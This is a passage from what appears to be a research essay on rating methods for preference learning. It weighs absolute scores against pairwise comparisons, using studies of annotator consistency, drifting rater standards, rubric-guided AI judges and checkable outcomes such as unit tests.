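The effect was small because the method uses only the difference between the ratings. The 43 points that both models gained cancel, so the difference changed by 19 points, which changes the target win rate by less than three percentage points. The improvement on chat still shrank by about a quarter, though this may be chance. A larger change in the difference would be a more demanding test.

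For the same reason, CHARM doesn't give a score an absolute meaning. Adding a constant to the scores of both policies leaves the correction unchanged. CHARM also needs policies that the public has already rated, and a developer's policy from last week has no rating. After every refit, a developer could apply the correction to the same two public models, which would keep at least the gap between their scores steady.

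### Inconsistent marks and rising standards

The main objection to absolute ratings is that people struggle to give them consistently, which is why preference learning turned to comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem with their judges and switched to comparisons, which were almost as useful as absolute ratings in their experiments on synthetic tasks.

Newer evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that experts agreed more on the ranking of paintings when the rankings came from comparisons (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from marks (0.70). The experts had made about 12 times as many comparisons as marks, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

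People don't always repeat their own marks either. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5 and later rated some pairs again. They repeated their overall mark in 16 of 24 cases, though the average change was only a third of a point. Marks can be very consistent on some tasks, however. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that nine people's ratings of language model responses had an average correlation of 0.97.

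Raters can agree closely at one time and still all raise their standards later. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), listeners re-rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by a full point, although their order stayed the same. Listeners tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, whatever the quality of the recordings they hear.

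Iterated training creates the same conditions, because annotators see better outputs each round. If their standards rise as fast as quality, the average rating stays level however much the policy improves. Comparisons avoid this problem because a stricter annotator marks down both answers.

Including old outputs in every rating session would reveal the change but might not fully correct it. In the speech tests, a significant difference between two of the old systems disappeared, so the scale had been compressed as well as shifted. Other researchers found that ratings depended on the other samples in the session even when every session included the same reference recordings.

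### Fixed descriptions and checkable outcomes

Defenders of absolute scores can reply that a mark drifts less if each grade has a fixed description. Wang and colleagues gave annotators such descriptions for strength of preference. For example, an answer was "much better" if it was correct and the other wasn't. Agreement on the raw judgements was still only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers discarded outlying judgements and pairs without a clear preference.

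Written criteria also help AI judges to some extent. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RewardVerse* that models asked to rate videos from 1 to 5 without criteria often gave nearly all of them similar high marks. They tested one model on 240 videos, scoring each video by averaging the five possible marks, with each mark weighted by the probability the model gave it. Adding criteria raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.26 to 0.47. The scores still differed from people's ratings, so the researchers also trained the judge.

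In some fields, experts seem to recognise quality more easily than they can describe it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either scored the answers against detailed criteria or compared them in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the criteria, and took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where 67% of comparisons and 54% of criteria scores put a pair in the intended order. The quality levels were created by varying the prompts, so the result may not hold for differences that arise in other ways.

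Checkable outcomes provide a much more stable standard. A maths problem can have a known final answer, and a program either passes its unit tests or fails, so the standard doesn't rise when the policy improves. But Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that no such checks exist for partial credit, open-ended answers or most proofs written in ordinary language. In law, the outcome of a case may not reflect the quality of a brief, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

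A chatbot has to handle all these tasks, so outcomes can fix the zero point for only some of its prompts. Extending the scale from one kind of prompt to another is risky even when both have checkable answers. Calibration on code remained poor when the correction was fitted on maths. Without the correction, only 74% of the programs that the model rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct.
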